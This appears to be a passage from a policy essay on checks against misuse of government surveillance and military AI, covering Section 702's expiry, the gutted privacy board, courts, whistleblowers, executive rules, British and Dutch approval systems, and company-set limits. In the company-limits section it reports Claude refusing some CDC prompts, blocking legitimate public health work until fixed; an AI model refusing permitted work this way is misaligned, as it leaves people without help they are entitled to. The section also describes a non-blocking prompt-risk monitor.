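The court may not have this opportunity again, because Section 702 has expired. Congress extended it from its original expiry date of April 20, 2026, to June 12, but a further temporary extension failed amid opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that collection can continue under the court's last yearly approval. That approval runs until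 March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

AI rivalry does not seem to have decided the fight over renewal. Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Each party was also divided over whether to require warrants for searches about Americans.

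H.R. 8035 would renew Section 702 unchanged, while S. 3893 would require warrants for those searches and narrow the range of companies that must assist. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to act quickly because he expects "a very different 702" next year.

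The expiry date has given reformers unusual influence. Normally they have to pass a new law over a likely veto, but now the agencies need Congress to act. A similar date in a law on military or intelligence AI would force officials to justify their powers regularly. But it would not bind a president who claimed the power to act without Congress. In June, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap.

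### The privacy board

The existing body most like Deeks's expert board is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Its members can read classified files, and they have helped expose misuse of Section 702. But the board can only advise, and it needs three of its five members for a quorum. In early 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The board cannot start new projects without a quorum, according to Just Security.

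Two of the removed members sued and won in May 2025 (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*), but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that decision in July. It later put the appeal on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority's reasoning concerned agencies that exercise executive power, for instance by issuing regulations or suing companies. The privacy board does neither, so its former members can argue that their case is different. In November,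 James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) still urged judges to side with them.

The board's staff have continued to publish. In April 2026 they praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might be missing threats by searching for Americans too rarely. Critics dismissed this as the view of one member. The full board had also called the program valuable in 2023, so praise alone doesn't show that the board has lost its independence. But the majority in 2023 also wanted a court to approve searches for Americans, and no Democrat is left on the board to press for that. The staff can still criticize the government. A report listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page faults the FBI's system for ranking domestic terrorism threats.

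A new AI board built on this model would be just as easy to disable. Congress could instead place the board in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be fired by the president. That board would be more independent but still could not order an agency to stop.

### Ordinary courts and whistleblowers

Ordinary federal courts can order an agency to stop, but only if someone who can show harm sues. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications. That June, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its customers' phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union was one of those customers, so it could sue, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the bulk collection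 of phone records, which the surveillance court had been approving since 2006, was illegal.

Anthropic could challenge its exclusion from government work in court because officials had announced it on social media, but people whom a secret model has selected for investigation would rarely get such notice.

Whistleblowers can supply information that judges lack. Intelligence employees may report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who can pass it to Congress. The law does not protect them if they give secrets to the press, and the official route can fail. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. Snowden's public leaks exposed a program that judges found illegal, but also many lawful foreign spying operations.

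AI may leave fewer potential whistleblowers, since a model can read mail that a government would otherwise need staff to read. Employees of AI companies may sometimes notice misuse instead, and a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect them from retaliation for reporting certain dangers and violations.

### Rules the executive sets for itself

Deeks observes that only the executive branch has imposed substantive rules on its use of national security AI. The most detailed came with Biden's October 2024 memorandum. They prohibit agencies from using AI to track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, or to infer people's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They also bar AI from making the final decision on a person's immigration status and require a human to remain involved in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

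Because the rule says "solely," an agency could track protesters with a model that also considered their travel. Agencies must list their high-impact systems every year but do not have to publish the lists, so outsiders cannot easily check compliance. Patel still described these requirements as current in July 2025. However, no statute protects the memorandum's rules, so a president can change them without asking Congress.

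The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is another internal rule. It permits such weapons but requires senior officials to review most new types before development and again before use. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel objects that the directive does not define "appropriate" or settle who is responsible if a weapon breaks the laws of war. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, so legislators should at least hear if the Pentagon weakens it.

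The department's attitude toward responsible AI has already changed. Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which demanded "any lawful use" of AI, covered the topic under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

### Prior approval in Britain and the Netherlands

In Britain, most intrusive surveillance requires approval from both a minister and a senior judge. Under a 2016 law, the judge, who works in the office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, must approve the warrant before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. The law applies this requirement to bulk collection as well as individual targets. The prime minister appoints the commissioner but generally cannot remove one without a vote of both houses of Parliament, which is much stronger protection than members of the American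 privacy board have.

The judges still depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2019 the commissioner found that MI5, the domestic security service, had been storing intercepted data without proper controls. Judges had approved warrants after receiving assurances that turned out to be wrong. Approval to collect data also does not determine how a model may later use it. In 2024 Parliament relaxed the approval rules for large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted such data to train AI.

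The Netherlands has a separate three-member review board, the TIB, which can include one technical expert. If the board finds a minister's permission for hacking or interception unlawful, the permission lapses. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 narrowed this prior review for operations against countries with offensive cyber programs, such as Russia and China. Bert Hubert, the board's technical expert, resigned in 2022 in protest at the planned law.

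This is one of the clearer cases of competition with autocracies changing a democracy's oversight, although the competition was more about hacking and spying than AI. But the law also strengthened oversight by giving a second watchdog, the CTIVD, binding power to stop some operations already under way. Supervision during an operation may suit AI better than a single approval at the start, because a system that runs continuously can change long after a judge has signed the warrant.

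### Limits set by the company

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions on the military's use of Claude. A monitor in the military's version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. If officers had broken the restrictions, the company might have learned of it only from a leak.

Limits trained into a model are harder to ignore. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The incident shows that a model can stop a government user from doing something, but also that it can block public health officials who have a legitimate need for answers.

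Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Anthropic is unelected and might give up its limits on use for money. But declining to sell a product for certain uses is far from commanding the armed forces, and Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Congress could write such limits into law so that they would not depend on a company's principles.

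Patel doubted in 2025 that AI companies would act as a check, because they were urging the government to adopt AI and warning against regulation. Anthropic's refusal a few months later is a partial exception, but the company suffered serious consequences for it, and Hegseth said its competitors had raised no such concerns. One supplier's limits have little effect if the government can buy a similar model elsewhere.

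### Ranking the checks

The ranking below gives equal weight to a check's independence from the executive and its power to stop an act. It is a judgment about the American system in late 2026.

| Rank | Check | Independence from the executive | Power to stop an act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary federal courts | High; judges have life tenure | High, if someone can sue |
| 2 | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | High, but it usually hears only the government | High for surveillance that needs its approval; none over weapons |
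| 3 | Congress | High under opposition control, often lower otherwise | High, but slow and subject to veto |
| 4 | AI companies | Medium; they are private but want government business | Can refuse to supply; little control after delivery |
| 5 | Whistleblowers | Low; most are government employees or contractors | None directly |
| 6 | Inspectors general | Low; the president can dismiss them | None; they recommend |
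| 7 | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Low; it has lost most of its members | None; it advises |

The table omits the executive's own rules because they have no independence. Britain's commissioner would rank close to the surveillance court.

Whistleblowers rank low by these measures, but the higher-ranked checks often depend on what they reveal. Leaks to reporters came before both the Church Committee and the ruling against bulk collection of phone records. If AI reduces the number of people who know what an agency is doing, Congress could require every high-risk system to keep a permanent record of its instructions and actions that the surveillance court and the intelligence committees can access directly.
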